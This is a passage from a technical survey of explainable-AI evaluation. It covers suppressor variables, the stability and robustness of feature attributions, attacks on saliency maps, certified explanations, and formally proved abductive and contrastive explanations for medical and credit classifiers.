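A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who takes "important to the model" to mean "related to the disease". Suppose a collapsed lung darkens a strip of the film by one unit, but the exposure varies from film to film. The strip's brightness is *e* − *c*, where *e* is the exposure and *c* is 1 for a collapse and 0 otherwise. A blank corner of the film has brightness *e*. A model that subtracts the strip's brightness from the corner's gets *c* exactly, so it diagnoses every patient correctly.

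The corner is a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the disease, but it improves the prediction by cancelling the noise in another feature. The gradient gives it a weight of 1, the same size as the strip's. A radiologist who sees a bright corner on the saliency map may well conclude that the model has learned a shortcut. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that this mistake can make a doctor lose trust in a sound model.

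*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how popular methods behave on a two-variable problem of this kind, with normally distributed data and correlated noise. Most of them give the suppressor some importance. The earlier study found the same in simulations with several methods, but cautions that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors affect explanations in practice.

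Both studies treat this as a failing of the methods. That is fair if an explanation is supposed to identify signs of disease, but it would not be an error under any of the faithfulness tests. Blacking out the corner would ruin the model's decisions, so an explanation that left the corner out would be unfaithful. Telling a suppressor from a shortcut requires looking at the data as well as the model. The drain alone predicts the label in the archive, whereas the corner is, on average, equally bright in sick and healthy patients.

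## Testing whether the explanation is stable

An explanation can pass the faithfulness tests on one film and still look quite different for an almost identical film, or for the same film after the hospital retrains the model. What this means depends on what changed in between. A tester can vary four things:

| What the tester varies | What a different explanation may mean |
|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The model uses different patterns for the two inputs, or the method is erratic |
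| The method's random draws | The method took too few samples |
| The training run | The data allow several models, which rely on different patterns |
| The explanation method | The methods measure different things, or at least one is wrong |

Differences between random draws are always error, and more computing time reduces them. In the other three cases, both explanations may be correct.

### Small changes to the input

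Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how fast an explanation changes as the input moves. Let *e*(*x*) be the list of attributions for an input *x*. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where *x*′ can be any input within a small distance of *x*, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean size. Maximum sensitivity, another common measure, leaves out the division:

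*S*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖

Suppose a loan application has two features, salary and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tester explains the original and two slightly altered versions:

| Application | Distance from original | Salary's attribution | Debt's attribution | Change in attributions | Change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | | |
| Version A | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 5 |
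| Version B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 2 |

The local Lipschitz estimate is 5, from version A, and the maximum sensitivity is 0.20, from version B. Version B would matter more to the applicant, because debt overtakes salary as the main reason. The Lipschitz estimate depends on the scale of the inputs. If the bank recorded both features on a scale from 0 to 100, the estimate would fall from 5 to 0.05. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. When features are categories, they compare each case with nearby real cases instead of invented ones.

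In their tests, LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods. The search for the worst *x*′ can miss it, so the estimates are lower bounds on instability. They allowed 200 queries per search for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower, so an equal number of queries might have shown those two to be even less stable. Gradient-based methods could also be unstable. One network assigned the same breed to a photograph of a dog and an almost identical copy, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two gradient maps were very different.

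A gradient-based explanation can be unstable even when the score is stable, because the gradient can jump while the score barely changes. Suppose a logit is the larger of 2*a* and 2*b*, with *b* = 0.500. At *a* = 0.501 the logit is 1.002, and the gradient is 2 for *a* and 0 for *b*. At *a* = 0.499 the logit is 1.000, and the gradient is 0 for *a* and 2 for *b*. The logit changes by only 0.002, but all the importance moves from *a* to *b*. The Lipschitz ratio, which is the change in the gradient divided by the change in the input, is about 1,400, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach the switch from opposite sides. ReLU networks contain many switches of this kind.

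### Changing the map on purpose

An attacker can search for small changes that make an explanation jump. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues), Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to show that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its saliency map. Dombrowski and colleagues then showed that an attacker can make the map match almost any chosen explanation without changing the model's prediction. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on the model's weights, which corrupt the explanations for many inputs at once without hurting performance. Some researchers have used such attacks to hide a model's bias. A vendor could, in principle, sell a hospital a classifier that detects chest drains but whose maps always highlight the lung's edge.

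Some maps change even without an attack or any real change to the model. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite an experiment in which adding a constant to the input data made several kinds of saliency map wrong, although the network's predictions were identical. The pneumothorax miniature, *z* = −2 + 1·*L* + 3·*D*, shows how this can happen. Suppose the hospital records the drain as 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, and changes the constant from −2 to −5 to compensate. Every film still gets the same score, but gradient times value now gives a visible drain a contribution of 6 instead of 3, and an absent drain 3 instead of 0.

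Repetto and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on eight networks, using images of skin lesions, retinas and children's chests. In their attack, they changed each pixel by at most 2/255, trying to reduce the importance of the features that the original map ranked highest while keeping the prediction the same. They compared the maps from before and after the attack by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. For a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the similarity was 0.31 for plain gradient maps and 0.64 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. But a measure that first blurs the maps, to compare regions instead of single pixels, gave 0.76 for plain gradients and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. A radiologist who only needs to know where to look might therefore find the two methods about equally stable.

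Ordinary image problems also changed the maps. These are the structural similarities for the same type of network on skin images, which it classified with 91% accuracy when they were clean:

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the map | kept by design | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
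| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was very stable under lower contrast but not under attack, so stability under one kind of change is a poor predictor of stability under another. For a different network, ConvNeXt, accuracy stayed at 93% under lower contrast, but the similarity of Grad-CAM's maps fell to 0.60. This is good evidence that the explanations were unstable, although some individual decisions may have changed even though accuracy did not.

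SmoothGrad's similarity is suspiciously constant. The method adds random noise to copies of the image, so two maps of the *same* image would also differ. Much of the gap between 0.62 and 1 may therefore come from this randomness rather than the corruption. A tester can check this by running the method twice on the unaltered image.

### Three per cent noise in business records

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested models that predict which customers will leave, which borrowers are bad risks and which employees will resign. They made 20 copies of each case, adding random noise of about 3% to the numerical features, and compared the SHAP values. Their index is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in the attributions to the size of the original attributions. Both parts of the ratio weight each feature in proportion to 1/*r*, where *r* is its importance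 rank, so changes in the most important features count most.

On the credit data, the index ranged from 0.89 for XGBoost, a set of decision trees trained in sequence, to 0.97 for a random forest, which averages trees trained separately. These figures may overstate stability, because the noise did not change categorical features, which make up 13 of the 20 features in the credit data. Results for staff resignations were worse. Few employees resign, so Văduva and colleagues also trained the models with synthetic examples of resignations added. This raised the accuracy of one model, LightGBM, from 86.4% to 87.4%, but its stability index fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and for some employees it was zero.

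The average can be high even when the most important part of the explanation changes. For the loan application above, the weights are 2/3 for salary and 1/3 for debt, and the index over versions A and B is 0.81. Văduva and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as highly credible, yet one of the two versions has a different main reason.

The index and the Lipschitz estimate also give very different results. Averaged over all the data, the random forest and CatBoost, another sequence of trees, were almost tied on the index, at 0.927 and 0.924. On a stability score based on the Lipschitz estimate, where 1 is also best, they got 0.84 and 0.31. Văduva and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to unimportant features whose attributions vary a lot. Different units may also contribute. By default, the SHAP program explains random forests in probabilities and boosted trees such as CatBoost in logits.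 A logit changes at least four times as much as the corresponding probability. This difference in scale raises the Lipschitz estimate but cancels out of the index.

### When an explanation ought to change

Stability and faithfulness can conflict. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, give the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a feature is below 3. Suppose the feature is an applicant's years in their current job, and the tree decides by debt if it is below 3 and by salary otherwise. Two applicants with 2.99 and 3.01 years are almost identical and may get the same decision, but the correct explanation is debt for the first and salary for the second. A method that gave both the same explanation would be more stable but less faithful.

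A method that returns the same map for every input has a Lipschitz estimate and a maximum sensitivity of zero. Zhou and colleagues mention an explanation that gives every feature an attribution of zero, which is easy to understand but completely wrong.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. A developer looking for faults needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand both the disease and the model needs the patterns that the model uses consistently, so the explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model. Such an explanation is reasonable for research, but risky when it supports a decision about a patient. If the model's answer depends partly on background noise, an explanation that leaves the noise out conceals a reason to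 distrust that answer.

Zhou and colleagues value stability mainly as an aid to understanding, because people can generalise more easily from explanations that change slowly. Their results show how badly people can go wrong when explanations are unstable. When a sentiment model classified one film review, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48. Words at least as positive as "memorable" had attributions of at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time, so anyone who inferred that threshold from the review would usually be wrong. To be right about 90% of the time, the range had to run from −0.01 to 1, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

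A poor stability score is therefore a reason to investigate before blaming the explanation method. The tester can take the two inputs whose explanations differ most and run a deletion test on each. If removing debt changes the model's score most at 2.99 years and removing salary does at 3.01, the explanations are right, and the model relies on a different feature for each applicant. If the model responds to the deletions in the same way for both, the method is at fault. A good stability score rules out erratic behaviour on the changes tested, but it is evidence for the method only if the explanation also changes when the features the model relies on change.

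Reporting how much the model's output changed is also helpful. Văduva and colleagues did this and found a rank correlation between prediction stability and explanation stability of 0.72 for random forests, but only 0.33 for LightGBM. The index therefore partly measures how smooth the model is for random forests, while for LightGBM a stable prediction under noise is only weak evidence that its explanation is stable too.

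### Intervals for attributions

Repeating the calculation and averaging the results reduces the variation caused by random draws. If a feature's attribution varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.01. This standard error covers only sampling error, for one model and one case.

To include the training run, one can use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data. A program draws as many cases as the dataset holds, with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% not at all. It trains a new model on this sample, computes the attributions and repeats the process many times. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all cases in each run, and then rank the features by

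RoSHAP = (1 − *P*₀) · *m*²/*s*

Here *P*₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, *m* is the median of the other totals, and *s* is the standard deviation. If salary has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, it scores 20. If debt has a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, it scores 32. Debt ranks higher although salary usually contributes more, so the ranking shows which features reliably matter rather than which feature matters most.

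Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on simulated data with 1,000 features, ten of which carried information about the class. A single SHAP run ranked four of the ten in its top ten and gave the strongest informative feature an attribution of zero. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, RoSHAP ranked seven in its top ten, with the strongest first. This is good evidence that a single run does not reliably identify the informative features. The single run may still have been faithful to its model, which may have relied on other features.

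They also prove that a feature's total is approximately normally distributed when no small group of cases dominates it, so ten runs may be enough to estimate its spread. The proof assumes that the attributions of different cases vary independently, which is doubtful because all the cases in a run share the same retrained model. The condition that no small group dominates also failed on a set of gene measurements from only 72 patients, and they used 500 runs there. Explanations are least stable on this kind of data.

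Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves, and a leaf's output is the share of its training cases that are positive. They imagine adding a few cases with unknown labels. If *n* of a leaf's *N* cases are positive and *m* unknown cases join them, the output could range from *n*/(*N* + *m*) to (*n* + *m*)/(*N* + *m*). With one unknown case, the range is 0.328 to 0.344 for a leaf with 20 positives out of 60, and 0.286 to 0.429 for a leaf with 2 out of 6. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so a program can quickly find the placement of the unknown cases that makes it largest or smallest.

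With two unknown cases, the three most important features for a patient whom their tree classified as not diabetic were:

| Feature | SHAP value (size) | Worst-case interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose had the largest single value, but its interval overlaps with that of body mass index, so Zhu and colleagues conclude only that these two were the main reasons and that age was secondary. For a second patient, glucose had an interval of 0.334 to 0.365 and no other feature's interval was close to it, so the claim that glucose mattered most holds.

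Two features' attribution intervals can overlap without making their order uncertain, as Zhu and colleagues note, because the features may not reach their extremes in the same model. Suppose a bank retrains its model 100 times, and for one applicant, income's attribution ranges from 0.22 to 0.38 and debt's from 0.20 to 0.33. If the two rise and fall together, income might still exceed debt by 0.01 to 0.05 every time, and the bank can safely say that income mattered most. If the difference ranges from −0.04 to 0.09, the bank can say only that income and debt were the two main reasons. A lender that has to list the key factors in order of effect should therefore compute the interval for the difference.

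Zhu and colleagues keep the structure of the trees fixed, so their intervals leave out much of the variation that retraining could cause. Still, the features with wider intervals also tended to vary more under the bootstrap, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The intervals also tended to be wider for cases near the decision threshold, so the borrowers and patients whose decisions are closest may get the least certain reasons.

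Even a narrow interval for an attribution's size doesn't show the direction of the effect. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that a feature can have the highest SHAP importance and no overall direction, as when a model predicts higher risk for both very low and very high blood pressure. They propose reporting each feature's importance alongside the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's output, with a confidence interval and a measure of how well the line fits.

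### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose every film in a hospital's archive shows both the lung's edge and a drain, or neither. One training run might produce the model *z* = −2 + 4·*L*, and another *z* = −2 + 4·*D*. Both models score every archive film 0.88 if it shows the two features and 0.12 if it shows neither, so no accuracy test on the archive can distinguish them. A faithful explanation would attribute the first model's score to the lung's edge and the second's to the drain. In the emergency department, an untreated patient's film shows only the edge, so the first model gives it 0.88 and the second gives it 0.12.

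Something similar happens with real data. In the gene study, Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two types of leukaemia from 7,129 measurements per patient. Three random splits of the patients into training and test sets all gave perfect test results, but the three genes that SHAP ranked highest differed substantially. In another experiment, the most important patch in a photograph of a ship was on the water in one training run and on the ship's body in another.

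Researchers call a collection of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set. Disagreement within the set shows that the data do not determine which pattern a model will use, not that the explanations are faulty, so a scientist should not treat the top gene from one run as a discovery. A hospital can benefit from the disagreement by choosing the model that relies on the lung's edge, with no loss of measured accuracy. For a borrower who has already been refused, only the model that made the decision matters, so averaging over models that the bank never used could give the wrong reasons.

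### When different methods agree

If nobody knows the right explanation, agreement between several methods might seem to be the best available evidence. Schuster and Boge borrow the idea from the philosophy of science, where a result gains support if methods with different weaknesses all reach it. They set out two criteria, each with two parts:

| Criterion | Should be alike | Should differ |
|---|---|---|
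| Explanation method robustness (one method) | Explanations of similar cases or similar models | Explanations of different cases or different models |
| Explanatory robustness (several methods) | Explanations of the same case or model | Explanations of different cases or different models |

A method with output *X* meets the first criterion if *X*(*a*) and *X*(*b*) are less than δ apart whenever cases *a* and *b* are less than ε apart, and more than δ′ apart whenever the cases are more than ε′ apart. The user chooses these tolerances. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the requirement that distant cases get different outputs, because two different cases sometimes have the same explanation. A method has to pass the test for single methods before its agreement with others counts.

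Requiring explanations to differ between models and between cases does the most to stop methods from agreeing for bad reasons. Three saliency methods that only detect edges would agree with one another, be stable, and give different maps for different films. But they would also give the same map for a trained network and a random one, so they would fail the requirement to differ between models. Schuster and Boge interpret the weight randomization results this way. They also cite Rudin's example of two radically different predictions with nearly identical saliency maps, which fails the requirement to differ between cases.

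The classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP is a harder test. Both methods can attribute its decisions to a harmless feature while it discriminates by race. They would give much the same explanation for an honest model that applied the harmless rule to everyone, although the two models treat real people differently. In principle this violates the requirement that explanations differ when models behave differently, but an auditor would notice only if they thought to compare the two models.

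Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. Several programs estimate Shapley values in different ways, but for the two-feature model in the previous section, all of them should give zero to the only feature that could change the output. Their agreement is not evidence that the explanation is correct, because the error comes from the formula they share. Agreement between methods that work differently, such as a gradient method and a deletion test, is stronger evidence.

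Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, but presenting their criteria as necessary conditions is still too strong. The decision tree's explanations are correct, yet they break the rule that similar cases need similar explanations. Two correct methods can also disagree, as the gradient and gradient times value do about the drain when a film shows none. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, but "explain this decision" is too vague a goal to rule out such disagreement. The criteria work better as warnings. A failure needs an explanation, and, as Schuster and Boge say, experiments in which the right answer is known are needed to determine how much a pass supports an explanation.

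### Certified explanations

A search for an unstable explanation can miss one that exists, so some researchers instead prove limits on how much an explanation can change. Wicker and colleagues do this for the gradient. Given a range for every pixel, such as its value plus or minus 0.004, their method computes lower and upper limits for each pixel's gradient. No image within those ranges can have a gradient outside the limits. The method can also allow every weight in the network to vary by a small percentage, so the limits still hold if someone tampers slightly with the model. Ordinary retraining usually changes the weights far more than that, so the limits don't cover it.

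The method carries the ranges through the network's calculations, first forwards to the output and then backwards to the gradient. This takes little computation, about as much as four predictions, but the resulting limits are wider than necessary. For instance, if *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, *x* − *x* is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so a network may fail to get a certificate even though no attack on its explanation would succeed. The basic method also requires layers that compute weighted sums, followed by functions that never decrease, such as ReLU.

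Wicker and colleagues get useful certificates by adding a penalty during training that keeps the limits close together. They report that theirs was the only training method to produce certifiably stable explanations on all six of their datasets, which included financial records and medical images. The penalty also makes the model less flexible. On a toy problem with two curved classes, a large enough penalty turned the network into a straight-line classifier, which has the same gradient everywhere but cannot follow the curve.

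Another approach leaves the model unchanged and averages its explanations over noisy copies of the input, much as randomized smoothing does with decisions. If every attribution lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance *d* can change an averaged attribution by at most about 0.4·*d*/σ. With σ = 0.25 and *d* = 0.1, that is 0.16. This limit follows only from the overlap between the two distributions of noisy copies, so it holds for any explanation method, including one whose maps have nothing to do with the model. Averaging also requires many explanations per case, and the limit applies to the average, which may not describe what the model did with the original input.

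## Explanations that are proved correct

Other researchers set out to prove that an explanation is correct, which a certificate of stability does not establish. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces this work to two independent teams. Marques-Silva objects that the usual methods can give an explanation that fits opposite decisions. For example, a bank might attribute a refusal to high debt and a short credit history, although its model approves other applicants with the same debt and history. A proved explanation rules out such cases by definition.

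An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the decision. As long as these features keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever values the others take. The set must contain nothing superfluous, so dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. Write κ(*x*) for the classifier's decision on an input *x*, and suppose the input to explain is *v*, with decision *c*. A set *X* guarantees the decision if

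for every *x* with *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, κ(*x*) = *c*

A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can alter the decision while all the others stay fixed, again with nothing superfluous. A set *Y* can alter the decision if

for some *x* with *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* outside *Y*, κ(*x*) ≠ *c*

An abductive explanation contains no superfluous features, but it may not have the fewest features possible. The same decision can have one abductive explanation with a single feature and another with three.

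The requirement "whatever values the others take" is very strict for an X-ray, because it includes images whose remaining pixels are random noise. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) therefore adds to both definitions the condition that *x* must lie within a distance ε of *v*.

### A classifier with three features

Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference with a classifier whose features can be any real numbers. The class is 1 if *x*₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4*x*₁ is at least *x*₂ + *x*₃, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) belongs to class 1, because *x*₁ is between 0 and 2, and 4*x*₁ is 4 while *x*₂ + *x*₃ is only 2.

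With no distance limit, changing any one feature can flip the decision. Setting *x*₁ to 3 breaks the first condition. Setting *x*₂ to 4 raises the sum to 5, which breaks the second, and changing *x*₃ can also break it. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1}, {2} and {3}, and the only abductive explanation is {1, 2, 3}.

If we now allow only inputs within an L1 distance of 1, the absolute changes to the three features can add up to at most 1. With *x*₁ fixed at 1, the sum *x*₂ + *x*₃ can rise only from 2 to 3, which is still below 4, so feature 1 alone guarantees the decision. The empty set does not, because lowering *x*₁ to 0.49 is within the limit and reduces 4*x*₁ to 1.96, just below 2, which changes the class to 0. Changing features 2 and 3 cannot flip the decision, even together, so {1} is also the only contrastive explanation.

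Repeating the calculation for other values of ε gives three different answers for the same input:

| L1 distance allowed | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | the empty set | none |
| Above 0.5, up to 2 | {1} | {1} |
| Above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |

In the top row the decision is robust, so it stays the same without holding any feature fixed.

### The link between explanations and adversarial examples

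To see how the two kinds of explanation are related, suppose instead that each feature can change independently by up to 1.5. Feature 1 can still flip the decision alone, but feature 2 cannot, because setting *x*₂ to 2.5 brings the sum only to 3.5. Features 2 and 3 together can flip it by bringing the sum to 5. The contrastive explanations are now {1} and {2, 3}, and the abductive ones are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

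Each abductive explanation shares a feature with each contrastive one. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if no member can be removed without losing this property. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any ε, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. This extends an earlier result for explanations without a distance limit.

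If a set of held features shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free, and changing them can flip the decision, so the held set does not guarantee the decision. Now suppose the held set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Any adversarial example within ε changes some set of features, and removing the superfluous ones from that set leaves a contrastive explanation. The held set includes at least one of the features that remain, so the adversarial example must have changed a held feature. No adversarial example within ε is therefore possible while the held features keep their values, which means the held set guarantees the decision. Since sharing a feature with every contrastive explanation is equivalent to guaranteeing the decision, the minimal sets with each property are the same. The argument in the other direction is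 similar.

Every adversarial example within ε therefore changes at least one feature of every abductive explanation. For example, the input (1, 2.5, 2.5) changes feature 2, which is in the explanation {1, 2}, and feature 3, which is in the explanation {1, 3}.

For a refused borrower, the link means that an application within ε can succeed only if it changes at least one feature in every abductive explanation. Such a change may not be enough, just as changing feature 2 alone is not. A contrastive explanation would tell the borrower more, especially if it is small, because it names a set of features whose change can reverse the refusal. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives algorithms for finding the smallest such set within a given distance.

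### Freeing one feature at a time

Because of this link, a program that checks robustness can also compute explanations. The checker needs to accept a list of held features and then either find an adversarial example within ε or prove that none exists. Huang and Marques-Silva use it as follows:

1. Hold every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature and ask the checker whether the decision can now change.
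3. If it can, hold the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Do the same for every other feature. Those still held at the end are an abductive explanation.

In the last example, freeing feature 1 allows a flip, so the algorithm holds it again. Freeing feature 2 doesn't allow a flip, so it stays free. Freeing feature 3 as well would allow one, so the algorithm holds feature 3, and the result is {1, 3}. If the algorithm had tried feature 3 before feature 2, the result would have been {1, 2}.

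One pass is enough, because freeing more features can only make a flip easier. If a feature had to be held fixed when few others were free, it still has to be held fixed at the end. An input with *n* features therefore takes *n* queries. A reversed version of the algorithm, which starts with every feature free, finds a contrastive explanation in the same number of queries.

An ordinary search for adversarial examples cannot replace the checker, because it could miss an input that changes the classifier's decision, and the algorithm would then leave a feature that matters out of the explanation. If the checker runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature as a precaution. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include unnecessary features.

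Each query can be very slow, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard and the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A film of 224 × 224 pixels needs 50,176 queries, one per pixel, which would take about 35 days at one minute each. Huang and Marques-Silva tested their algorithm on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each had 300 ReLU units, compared with about 20 for earlier methods, but only five input features, so five queries were enough.

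### Scaling to image networks

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents a program called FaVeX that makes the queries faster. FaVeX tests features in batches at first and switches to single features once the batches stop helping. It also starts each search for a flip from the input that came closest to flipping in the previous search, and varies only the newly freed feature. For a network with 20 units that reads handwritten digits, this cut the average time per image from 183 seconds to 21. The explanations contained about 71 of the 784 pixels.

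On large networks the checker mostly times out, so FaVeX can also treat timeouts differently. Instead of holding an unresolved pixel, it lets the pixel keep varying in later queries, which makes flips easier to find. These are the averages for digits when each pixel can change by up to a quarter of the brightness range:

| Units in the network | After a timeout | Pixels in the explanation | Pixels with a flip found | Time per image |
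|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 | hold the pixel | 248 | 0 | 45 minutes |
| About 25,000 | keep varying it | 255 | 160 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | hold the pixel | 452 | 0 | 4 hours |
| About 230,000 | keep varying it | 457 | 207 | 74 minutes |

The zeros mean that the usual algorithm held all of those pixels only because the checker stopped without an answer. The new treatment is a clear improvement, though the results for the largest network come from just three images.

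A flip found in this way is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the unresolved pixels were varying at the same time. De Palma and colleagues give a small example, a network trained on breast cancer data with nine features, in which the checker timed out on feature 7. Changing feature 8 can flip the decision only if feature 7 varies too, but FaVeX lists feature 8 among the most important features.

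Freeing many pixels in one step would save more time, but pixels that are harmless separately can flip the decision together, as features 2 and 3 do in the three-feature example. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by computing an upper limit on how much each pixel can reduce the predicted class's lead over a rival. Suppose the predicted class's logit is certain to lead by at least 10 while all the pixels are held, and three pixels can reduce that lead by at most 2, 3 and 7. The program can free the first two together, because 2 + 3 is less than 10, but not all three, because the total would be 12. The limits are loose when many pixels can vary, so FAME first assumes that only a few do, frees what it can, recalculates the limits and repeats.

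On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7 seconds for explanations averaging 322 pixels, while VeriX+, the best earlier program, took 185 seconds for explanations averaging 338. On a fully connected network for the same signs, however, FAME's explanations were longer, averaging 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+.

FAME also produced explanations for a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. With changes of up to 2/255 allowed, FAME's main step took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, leaving 548 in the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. The full procedure adds a step that can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably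 cover different sets of images. Either way, the explanation contains more than half the picture. It is also minimal only relative to FAME's limits, and a more precise checker might free more pixels.

This ResNet has only five convolutional layers, and its developers trained it to resist adversarial examples, which makes proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues' larger networks had similar training. The researchers acknowledge that even these are small by the standards of many real applications.

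### Short explanations from simpler models

Proved explanations are much more usable for tables of data, particularly if the model has a suitable structure. A neural additive model computes its logit as a sum

*z* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

in which each *f*ᵢ is a small neural network that receives a single feature. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find the smallest abductive explanation of all.

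Suppose an applicant's logit is 3.2 above the threshold for approval. Within ε, a change in debt can lower it by up to 3, and changes in salary, savings and years of employment can lower it by up to 1 each. Holding only debt fixed guarantees approval, because the other three features can lower the logit by only 3 in total. But if the one-at-a-time algorithm frees debt first, it has to hold the other three fixed. The resulting explanation has no superfluous features, but it is three times as long as necessary.

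Bassan and colleagues avoid this by first ranking the features by the largest drop each can cause. To do so, the checker only has to examine the small networks, and it can examine them in parallel. A binary search then finds how many of the top features to hold. With 32 features, this takes about five queries to the whole model instead of 32. The average sizes and times were:

| Data | Smallest explanation | One at a time, basic order | One at a time, least sensitive first |
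|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method was slower on the loan data, but a list of five or six features is short enough for a lender to read and discuss with an applicant. Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing the proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each small network. This took only a few seconds, but just 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the loan data guaranteed the decision. These low rates are strong evidence that proofs are useful even for a model people consider easy to read.

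Decision trees can also benefit from proved explanations. Marques-Silva notes that the path through a tree may include conditions that make no difference to the decision. Suppose a tree approves applicants with low debt if they earn over 30,000, and those with high debt if they earn over 50,000. The path for an applicant with low debt who earns 60,000 includes both debt and earnings, but the earnings alone guarantee approval.

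An additive model cannot represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when the salary is low. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of features makes finding the smallest explanation as hard as it is for neural networks in general. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially. The problem becomes manageable again if few interactions overlap, or if one accepts a stricter guarantee.

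Under the stricter guarantee, a free feature may take different values in different parts of the sum. Suppose a feature that is 0 or 1 appears in two parts. The first part contributes −2 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while the second contributes 3 when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can safely vary. The stricter test also allows for the impossible combination of −2 and −2, so it keeps the feature fixed. Its explanations are always valid but may be longer than necessary. On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues still obtained much shorter explanations than the one-at-a-time algorithm did.

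### Pixel lists, distances and drains

A list of 452 pixels out of 784 is too long to explain much about a decision. Its length also depends on the order in which the program tests the pixels. For one small traffic-sign network, De Palma and colleagues got explanations averaging 352 pixels with their own order and 737 with an earlier one. Marques-Silva describes shortening explanations by requiring the decision to hold with high probability instead of certainty, but Huang and Marques-Silva doubt this will become practical for deep networks.

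The choice of ε causes a deeper difficulty. If a decision is robust within ε, its abductive explanation is empty, as in the top row of the three-feature table. This could easily happen with a pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains, since changing each pixel by two grey levels would not hide a drain. The explanation would be proved correct but would leave out the drain. If ε were large enough to hide the drain, every other free pixel could change by as much, and the guarantee would have to cover images that look nothing like an X-ray. A short explanation may therefore mean only that ε was small or the model robust, not that the model uses few features.

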